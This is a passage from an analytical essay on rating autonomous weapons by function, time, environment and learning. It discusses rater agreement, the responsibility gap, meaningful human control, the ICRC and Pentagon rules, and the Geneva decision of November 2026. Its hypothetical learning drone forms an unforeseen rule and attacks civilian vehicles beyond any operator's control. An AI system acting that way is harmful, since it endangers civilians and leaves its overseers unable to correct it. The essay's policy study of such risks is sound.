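Six of the thirteen have no counterpart among the four ratings, and the most important of these is probably necessity. A profile describes how much freedom people give a system but not whether they need to. A gun on a ship with seconds to stop a missile could have the same profile as a gun on a patrol boat that could wait an hour for orders, even though the case for automatic fire is strong for the ship and weak for the patrol boat.

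The CNA dimension for mission duration and area explicitly links time and environment. If a drone stays out longer or flies further than planned, the assessment people made before launch may no longer apply. The link is less direct in the four ratings, where a rater has to notice that a longer flight can bring the drone within reach of a town.

Stumborg and colleagues want procurement officials to rewrite the questions as contract requirements, and commanders to use them as a checklist before an operation. The checklist would be much more thorough than four ratings, but also much slower. At one minute per question, a commander would need more than nine hours to answer all 565. The two methods could be combined by using the ratings to decide which parts of the checklist deserve the most time. If a system had a 4 for learning, for example, an officer would start with the questions on testing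 and audit logs.

### Lethality, scale and communications

Two weapons with the same profile can do very different amounts of harm. A loitering munition with a one-kilogram warhead and one with a 500-kilogram warhead could both rate (3, 1, 2, 0). ALFUS counts lethality among the functions that make a task more complex, so arming a vehicle would raise the count by one, whatever the weapon's size.

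The profile is also the same for one drone and for 10,000 identical ones, unless they coordinate as a swarm and so need a group rating. ALFUS does better because its measures of a mission include the number of machines involved. The difference matters most for faults that identical machines share, like those of the 10,000 stored drones.

Communications affect the function rating only when losing them would change what the machine can do alone. Suppose two guns fire automatically, and people have a reliable link to one and no link to the other. Both rate 3 for function, but people can stop only the first. CNA's command-and-control dimension covers this difference, and ALFUS includes jamming and dropped connections in its description of the environment.

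There is little reason to add three more scales for these facts. Armed forces already measure warheads in kilograms and count their drones, and they can test how often and how quickly a stop command gets through. Listing those figures beside the profile would preserve more information than three extra ratings from 0 to 4, and people could still compare the profiles.

### Would two raters agree?

A rating is of little use if it depends on who assigns it. The four scales are new, and nobody has yet tested whether independent raters would agree. Huang and colleagues warned that assessments of an operator's workload, one of their own measures, "can be highly subjective" because evaluators notice different things, and the result can depend on training, experience and even physical condition. They also left for later the question of how much a small change in the inputs would alter a system's scores.

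Raters would probably agree most on time, if they had the maintenance log. Learning should also be fairly easy to rate for a system with a frozen model and no memory, though a rater could miss an indirect route, as with the undersea vehicle's microphones. Function would cause more disputes, especially over whether a person who approves targets really decides on them. Environment would probably be the hardest, because two experts can reasonably disagree about whether a list of variables is complete, and both may overlook the same variable.

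Part of the disagreement would come from raters describing different situations. One might rate Phalanx in automatic mode at sea and another under crew approval in harbour, and both would be right. A rating form should therefore specify the mode, task, place and update plan before anyone assigns a number.

A simple test would give two raters the same files on 20 systems and count how often they agree. The count can be misleading when most systems are alike. Suppose each rater gives 18 systems a 0 for learning and two systems a 4, and they agree on 18 of the 20. That is 90 per cent agreement, but they agree on only one system that learns. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

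kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each assigned 0s and 4s at random in these proportions would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of systems. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses would suit these scales better, since a disagreement between 3 and 4 is less serious than one between 0 and 4.

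Two raters would agree on whole profiles less often than on single ratings. If they agreed on each of the four dimensions 90 per cent of the time, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would give the same full profile to about 66 per cent of systems. If they agreed on each dimension 80 per cent of the time, they would give the same profile to about 41 per cent. Raters should therefore report ranges as well as single numbers, and a test should check whether the ranges overlap.

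### Rating a machine from the outside

Raters often have no documentation for a machine, especially when it belongs to an enemy. Earlier measures generally require knowledge of a system's goals and design, which an observer in the field does not have. A machine may also behave more or less autonomously in use than its designers stated. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, proposes rating a machine by what it does.

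One of those earlier measures, by M. Meakin, compares how often a system's surroundings change with how often a supervisor intervenes. If the surroundings change 50 times and the supervisor intervenes five times, the system has handled 90 per cent of the changes by itself. The measure is attractively simple, but it would give a landmine 100 per cent because no supervisor intervenes in its operation.

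Pittman's method compares a machine's actions with a human's. Sensors record what the machine does, such as turning left or right, and a computer looks up each action in a table of human actions. The computer then writes the machine's actions and the human's as two strings of symbols and calculates their edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into the other. If a human driver would go left, straight, right, and the machine goes left, left, right, straight, the distance is 2, because one action has to be replaced and another added. The greater the distance, the more autonomous the machine is supposed to be. A score below 2 corresponds to level 1 on a five-level scale for driverless cars, a score from 2 to 2.9 to level 2, and so on up to level 5.

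Pittman presents this as a theoretical framework and has not tested it on a real system. The result is only a minimum, since a machine may have abilities it did not use while someone was watching. The method also requires a table of human actions for each type of machine. An enemy could also deceive the sensors.

A more basic problem is that behaving unlike a human is not the same as being independent of humans. A remotely controlled truck with a faulty steering cable would score high because it weaves about, while a driverless truck that had learned to copy a careful driver would score low. A plain count of differences also grows with observation time, so the same truck could reach a higher level just because someone watched it for longer.

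Observation can still provide evidence for some of the four ratings. An observer can rate the environment almost as well as the owner can, because much of that rating depends on the place and the task. If a drone completes its attack after jammers have cut its radio link, it can evidently carry out that step alone, so its function rating is at least 2. An observer would need further evidence to tell whether it can also choose a new target, such as what it does when the original target disappears.

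Time and learning are much harder to separate from outside. Suppose a drone attacks a wooden decoy on Monday and an identical drone ignores the same decoy on Thursday. The enemy's engineers may have sent out an update on Wednesday, which would suggest a low time rating, or the drones may have learned to recognise the decoy on their own, which would suggest a high learning rating. If every drone changed its behaviour at once, that would suggest an update. But a fleet that pools what it learns would also change all at once, so observers might need to capture a drone to settle the question.

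## What the ratings imply for human control and responsibility

An autonomy profile records how little people constrain a machine, which affects who can fairly be held responsible for what it does. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft with a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misidentified the soldiers, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow argued that nobody could justly face one for the machine's attack.

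### The responsibility gap

Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Sparrow's argument has five steps:

1. Fighting with a weapon is wrong if, typically, nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. People deserve blame only for what they could control.
3. Nobody controls what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
4. The weapon itself cannot deserve blame.
5. Fighting with such a weapon is therefore wrong.

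Sparrow supports the first step by writing that an army which kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. The victims' relatives are entitled to know who decided on the deaths and why, and courts need someone to prosecute. Ordinary accidents do not break the rule that someone must be responsible, because the rule concerns what is typical of a weapon.

For the third step, Sparrow considers programmers and commanders. Programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns may act on its experience more than on their code. Blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. A commander who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, but Sparrow thinks this stops being fair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders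 no longer determine what it attacks.

The fourth step depends on what counts as punishment. Damaging a robot would punish it only if it suffered, and only if people would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would in effect be a soldier, so sending it to war would no longer spare soldiers' lives. Sparrow compares less advanced machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be blamed.

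The four ratings bear almost entirely on the third step. Whether blame requires control is a moral question that can't be answered from maintenance logs. A machine rated 4 on every dimension would be no more capable of suffering than a landmine.

High ratings for function, time and environment weaken control but usually leave a human decision to examine. If a weapon rated 3 for function attacks the wrong truck, nobody chose that truck, but people chose the category of target and the search area. If the software was out of date, someone skipped the update or launched the weapon anyway. If the software had no variable for surrender, a designer left it out, or an officer sent the weapon somewhere people might surrender. Investigators may examine these decisions and find that everyone behaved reasonably.

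Unchecked learning makes it harder to assign responsibility. When a learning drone approves attacks on civilian vehicles because they are parked beside a hospital's generator trucks, it applies a rule it learned after engineers had tested it and the commander had launched it. At a learning rating of 4, nobody could see the rule or reverse it in time. The engineers can truthfully say that their tests were sound, and the commander that the drone had passed them.

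Sparrow's argument, however, concerns future systems with something like desires, beliefs and values, and Sparrow accepted that existing weapons raise no new problem of this kind. Sparrow also conceded that if a weapon were merely unpredictable, the comparison with artillery might hold and the commander would remain responsible. The argument therefore depends on the further claim that the machine really chooses, and Sparrow admitted that the nature of this choice "must remain somewhat mysterious". A learning drone that has linked trucks with launchers has made no choice in that sense, so any responsibility gap has to come from its unpredictability alone.

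### Commanders who know the risk

Miller argues that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for unjust harm if they deployed a weapon that they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller also applies the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when people know too little about a technology to tell whether using it would respect their other moral principles.

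This reply works well for the learning drone, whose commander did not control the rule about generator trucks but did control whether a drone that could form such rules took off with a weapon. A signed profile would make the commander's responsibility easier to prove, because an officer who had accepted a rating of 4 for learning would find it hard to claim surprise at such a rule. If the raters had carelessly given the drone a 2 for learning, much of the blame would shift to them.

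Blame for taking a risk is still different from blame for a death. Suppose 100 commanders each launch a drone that they know has a 1 per cent chance of destroying a civilian vehicle. On average, one drone will. All 100 commanders took the same risk, but an army that investigates only when there are victims will ignore about 99 of them. To act on Miller's principle, it would have to discipline people for reckless launches that harmed nobody.

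The reply also leaves open what to do about risks that were reasonable to take. If the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle was 1 in 100,000 and the target was important, the commander may have done nothing wrong, and a dead driver's family will have nobody to blame. By Sparrow's own rule, such blameless deaths count against the weapon only if they are typical of it. The responsibility gap therefore depends partly on the weapon's error rate, which is hard to measure if the weapon changes in use.

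### Responsibility shared by groups

Some philosophers would hold the group itself responsible when no member is. Suppose three officers may field a drone only if the software is recent, the area is clear and the tests were adequate. They vote on each condition separately, and each officer doubts a different one. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the panel approves the drone even though all three officers oppose fielding it. The philosopher Philip Pettit described puzzles of this kind.

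On this view, the panel or the whole army is responsible for the decision, much as companies pay fines and states face sanctions. That would give the victims' families an answer, but nobody can imprison an army, and taxpayers who had no say would pay any fine. A loose militia that buys drones may be too disorganised to count as a group that can make decisions. The example also includes an individual who is easy to overlook, the person who wrote the rules under which officers vote on each condition but never on the launch itself.

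Miller prefers to hold individuals responsible, but jointly. In one example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew studies close-up video and concludes that he is burying one, the commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each person is responsible for their own part and shares responsibility for the man's death. A machine cannot be one of the partners because it cannot share the purpose that makes the killing a joint action.

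Armed forces can also design roles that assign responsibility in advance. Miller proposes holding analysts responsible for their independent judgements about targets and letting operators refuse unlawful orders. If many small failures led to a disaster, the whole unit might be criminally liable, including members who only failed to stop or report the others. Punishment could vary with each person's contribution.

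A new role closes the gap only if the person in it can do the job. An officer who is "responsible for learned behaviour" but cannot inspect what the drone has learned is a scapegoat. If the officer has the time, test results and authority to reject each night's changes, the drone's learning rating falls to 2, and the officer can fairly be held responsible for the rule about generator trucks.

Joint responsibility is less helpful for dividing blame when hundreds of people each contributed a little. Like every rule in war, it is also hard to enforce against a government that does not want to investigate.

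### Meaningful human control

Much of the diplomatic debate is about "meaningful human control" rather than blame. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. It is appealing because people can require control without first agreeing on what makes a machine autonomous.

Miller points out that "meaningful" control has at least two senses. In the narrow sense, control is meaningful if it is effective, so the controllers must understand the weapon, know how it is being used and be able to operate it competently. In the wider sense, the controllers must also be morally responsible people, or the control must even lead to morally correct actions. An officer who deliberately and skilfully bombs a crowded market has control in the narrow sense, but not in the sense that requires morally correct action.

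Control also comes in degrees. Learning makes a weapon less predictable, which reduces human control but does not necessarily end it. Miller therefore restates the argument for a ban: people have some control over such a weapon, but it "is not meaningful because it is not morally acceptable". If "meaningful" just means "enough to be acceptable", however, a requirement for meaningful control doesn't specify how much control people should have. Two governments could both agree to it even if one believed that a person must approve every shot and the other believed that drawing a search area was enough.

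Vague terms can work in law. Courts have long used terms such as "reasonable care", and more states may sign a treaty if its wording is vague. But courts give such terms their meaning by deciding thousands of cases, and very few attacks in war reach a court.

Some writers have tried to make the requirement more definite. An article for military readers, Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, argues that humans must control the weapon while it is in use, and that their input at earlier stages cannot substitute for this. Armed forces may therefore have to design and use these weapons at human speed. By that standard, neither an advance control directive nor a well-drawn search area would be enough on its own. The standard is clear but very strict, since a ship's gun running at human speed would often fire too late to stop a missile.

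The article also cites a 2020 report by SIPRI and the Red Cross that divides the means of control into limits on the weapon itself, limits on where people use it, and arrangements for people to supervise and intervene. Armed forces can combine these, so a weapon with little supervision might still be acceptable if the other two kinds of control are tight. This raises the question of how far one kind of control can replace another.

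### Control that varies with the weapon

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, reject a single standard for all weapons. They argue that the level of control required should depend on the weapon and how people use it, but that at every level people must be able to act as a safeguard if the weapon goes wrong, bear legal responsibility, and make the decisions that affect human life as moral agents.

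Their default is the highest levels of human control, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. Exceptions require international agreement between states on a particular kind of weapon and use, so whoever wants less control has to argue for it.

Autonomy profiles could help to define the exceptions. The table gives one illustrative set of rules.

| Profile | Least control required | Example |
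|---|---|---|
| Function 0 or 1 | No special rule on targeting | Undersea survey vehicle |
| Function 2 | A person with time, independent evidence and freedom to refuse decides on each target | Supervised drone |
| Function 3, nothing else above 1, and only objects as targets | A person watches the weapon and can stop it | Phalanx on the open sea |
| Function 3, environment 2, nothing else above 1, and only objects as targets | The same, and someone keeps checking that the area is clear | Harpy with revised software over a watched desert, if its operators can call it off |
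| Any other profile with function 3, or any with function 4 | Not allowed to attack unless people bring its function rating down to 2 | Landmine; learning drone |

Under these rules, Harpy with a two-year-old radar list would fail only on its time rating, which its owners could fix by revising the software. The learning drone fails on three ratings. If people approved every target, its function rating would fall to 2 and the rules would allow it to fly over a town, but its operators would then have to handle the difficulties of that environment.

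The rules would also require the level of human control to change during an operation. For example, Phalanx would need the crew's approval for each shot once its ship reached a harbour beside an airport. Requiring approval would be sensible on most days but could be fatal during a missile attack.

An army that rates its own weapons has an obvious incentive to choose a rating of 1 over 2, and a sharp cut-off strengthens that incentive. Inspectors would need to see maintenance logs and design documents, which armed forces guard closely. The rules also do not cover warhead size. States could add limits on it, but each addition would give them another point to disagree on.

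### Existing and proposed rules, by dimension

Three sets of rules show how far states have already accepted this. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 binds the American armed forces but is not international law. The expert group in Geneva has agreed on principles and produced several drafts. The most detailed proposals are in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

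The laws of war require people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and the user of an autonomous weapon can do this only before switching it on. The ICRC therefore concludes that each attack begins at activation, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree. On this view, the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. Someone who sends a weapon to search a road for six hours, unlike someone who fires a guided missile at one lorry, has to justify an attack on any vehicle the weapon might mistake for a target. The ICRC considers such a judgement possible only if strict limits keep down the number of possible outcomes.

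**Function.** The ICRC wants users to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in time and switch it off, as far as feasible. If they cannot, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself. Limiting the number of attacks one weapon can make would also restrict how far an error spreads. The Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent. It exempts certain weapons from its ban only if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions.

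The American directive requires "appropriate" human judgement but does not define a level. Its 2023 text exempts some weapons from the senior review that most new autonomous weapons need. These include supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks by missiles or other objects. Phalanx fits this exemption, so the American rules already vary with the weapon. In 2019 the Geneva group agreed that human judgement is essential to using these weapons lawfully, but it did not specify when a person must exercise it.

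The ICRC's paper does not cover software that only advises people, so its proposals do not apply to a system such as Lavender, which can rate 3 for function if its reviewers approve nearly everything. The ICRC has addressed such software separately.

The ICRC would limit how long a weapon operates, because circumstances can change between activation and attack. The American directive similarly requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further instructions.

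Both rules concern the length of the operation rather than the age of the software. A Harpy that flies for three hours with a two-year-old radar list would satisfy a six-hour limit. The ICRC expects commanders to use up-to-date information, and the directive requires that people can correct the software quickly, but neither sets a maximum time between revisions. A treaty could easily set one, perhaps with different limits for a quiet ocean and an active front.

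The ICRC's proposals are strictest on environment. It would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects, and to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. A house or a bridge becomes a lawful target only because of its purpose or use, which a general description of the object does not capture. The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, whose legal status can change within moments when they surrender or are wounded. Together these limits would exclude nearly every use with an environment rating of 3 or 4.

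The history of landmines supports the ban on targeting people. States first restricted mines in 1980, and in 1996 they added rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines remain active. Most states still found these rules insufficient for mines that a person sets off, and agreed in 1997 to ban them. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal. The American directive has no equivalent ban, although its exemptions for defensive weapons apply only when the targets are objects.

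**Learning.** The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose workings and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. It worries most about machine learning that changes how a weapon works after activation, since the weapon may then apply force in circumstances its user did not foresee. It thinks such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore already illegal. It also holds that the state must carry out a new legal review if learning changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets. The American directive's rules on retesting have much the same effect on a strict reading. In Geneva, a 2021 chair's draft noted that self-learning could make weapons unpredictable and called for legal reviews based on a full understanding of what a weapon can do.

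The ICRC's wording is sometimes broader than its argument. It lists weapons "which incorporate machine learning" among those likely to be unpredictable, which would include weapons with frozen models. These models can be opaque, but they do not change during use. The learning rating covers only such change, so regulators concerned about opacity would need a separate requirement to address it.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

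Member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but did not agree to do so. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The conference instead gave the group of experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

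The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. JURIST reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding protocol or were open to negotiating one.

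Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general had jointly urged states to conclude such negotiations by 2026, a deadline states will now miss. On 24 November the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued the case before the UN Security Council. The ICRC (2026) published her speech under a title stating that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

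The dispute over existing law is narrower than the speeches suggest. The ICRC and Russia agree that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and the ICRC thinks a rigorous legal review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. But states disagree about which limits follow from the law, and each reviews its own weapons. Even a voluntary text would be useful if it set a maximum age for software or specified when a learned change requires a new review, whereas a binding text that only required "appropriate" control could let every government continue as before.

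### When military need justifies less control

Armed forces have serious reasons for wanting weapons that rate high on some dimensions of autonomy. An enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, some attacks come too fast for people to respond, and machines can take risks that would otherwise fall on soldiers. Because of these pressures, Sparrow expects a requirement for human approval to last only for the short to medium term.

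Each reason for reducing human control applies only to particular tasks. Protecting soldiers justifies taking the pilot out of the aircraft, but a remotely piloted drone does that while a person still chooses the targets. The risk to soldiers supports a higher function rating only when remote control is impossible or too slow. Even then, an army may not simply transfer the risk to civilians, since the law requires it to take all feasible precautions to spare them.

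Lost communications are a stronger reason for autonomy, though they may justify less of it than it seems. When a drone loses its link, it can return, circle, finish an attack on a target its operator has chosen, or look for a new target. Only the last raises the function rating from 2 to 3. The original American directive of 2012 drew a similar line by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select new targets after losing contact. An army that wants the higher rating needs to show why losing the chance to attack a new target would be worse than attacking the wrong one.

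Speed is the most convincing reason, and Miller's analysis of it is helpful. Miller would prefer a person to approve each attack wherever that works. But some weapons that act unless a person stops them may be acceptable in three situations:

- People have enough time and information to make a sound judgement about every attack before it happens.
- So many attackers arrive at once that nobody can judge each one, but a person can decide whether the defence should begin and can stop it at any time.
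- A single attacker arrives too fast for any informed judgement, with civilians close by, and would kill a great many people if it got through.

Letting a defensive system fire without a person assessing each target is easier to justify in a massed attack than it first appears. If 60 missiles arrive over five minutes and a person needs 20 seconds to assess each one, the crew can assess only 15. But the crew can judge whether a raid is under way, and that one judgement covers all 60 missiles if nothing else is in the sky.

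The lone attacker is much harder, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose an attacker that gets through would kill 500 people. Shooting down any object kills ten people on the ground, plus another 150 on board if it is an airliner. If *p* is the chance that the object is an attacker, the expected number of deaths is 160 − 150*p* if the gun fires and 500*p* if it does not. Firing leads to fewer deaths on average when *p* is above about 25 per cent.

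The value of *p* depends on both the gun's accuracy and the share of objects that are hostile. Suppose the gun recognises 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of airliners. During an attack, when 100 of every 1,000 objects are hostile, a flagged object has a 92 per cent chance of being an attacker. Firing then leads to about 23 expected deaths, against 458 for holding fire. In a quiet month, when one object in 1,000 is hostile, the chance is 9 per cent, and firing leads to about 147 expected deaths, against 45 for holding fire. The same gun in the same harbour should therefore be on automatic during the attack and under crew approval in the quiet month.

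Counting expected deaths does not settle whether an attack is legal, because the law also forbids directing attacks at civilians and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. But the calculation shows that an attack being too fast for people to respond to only partly justifies autonomy. Someone still has to decide that the situation makes an attack likely, and people usually have time to make that decision.

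The ICRC adds that an army cannot choose a weapon that is too fast to supervise and then argue that supervision was not feasible. If a slower weapon would have allowed people to step in and prevent harm to civilians, the law may require the army to use that one. Less control is therefore easiest to accept when no weapon that is easier to control would do the job and people can still stop the one they use. The other three ratings should also be low, because a gun that has to fire within seconds leaves people no time to notice outdated software, a missing variable or a false rule it has learned.

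None of the three military reasons, which are speed, lost links and long missions without updates, supports unchecked learning. The need for speed is an argument against it, and a drone that has lost its link can finish its task with the model it had at launch. Long missions are a better argument for learning, but they do not require it in target recognition.

Competition may push armies towards weapons that work without human oversight. Sparrow warns that once one country fields them, every other country has a powerful incentive to follow. This is hard to reverse. Some military powers, for example, will not give up landmines before their rivals do. The ICRC notes that the most successful bans came before armies had put the weapon into use, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. Navies have used automatic defensive guns for decades, so states are unlikely to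 renounce them. But few if any systems in service learn continually, so states could still ban weapons that attack on the basis of unchecked learning before any country has an arsenal of them to protect.
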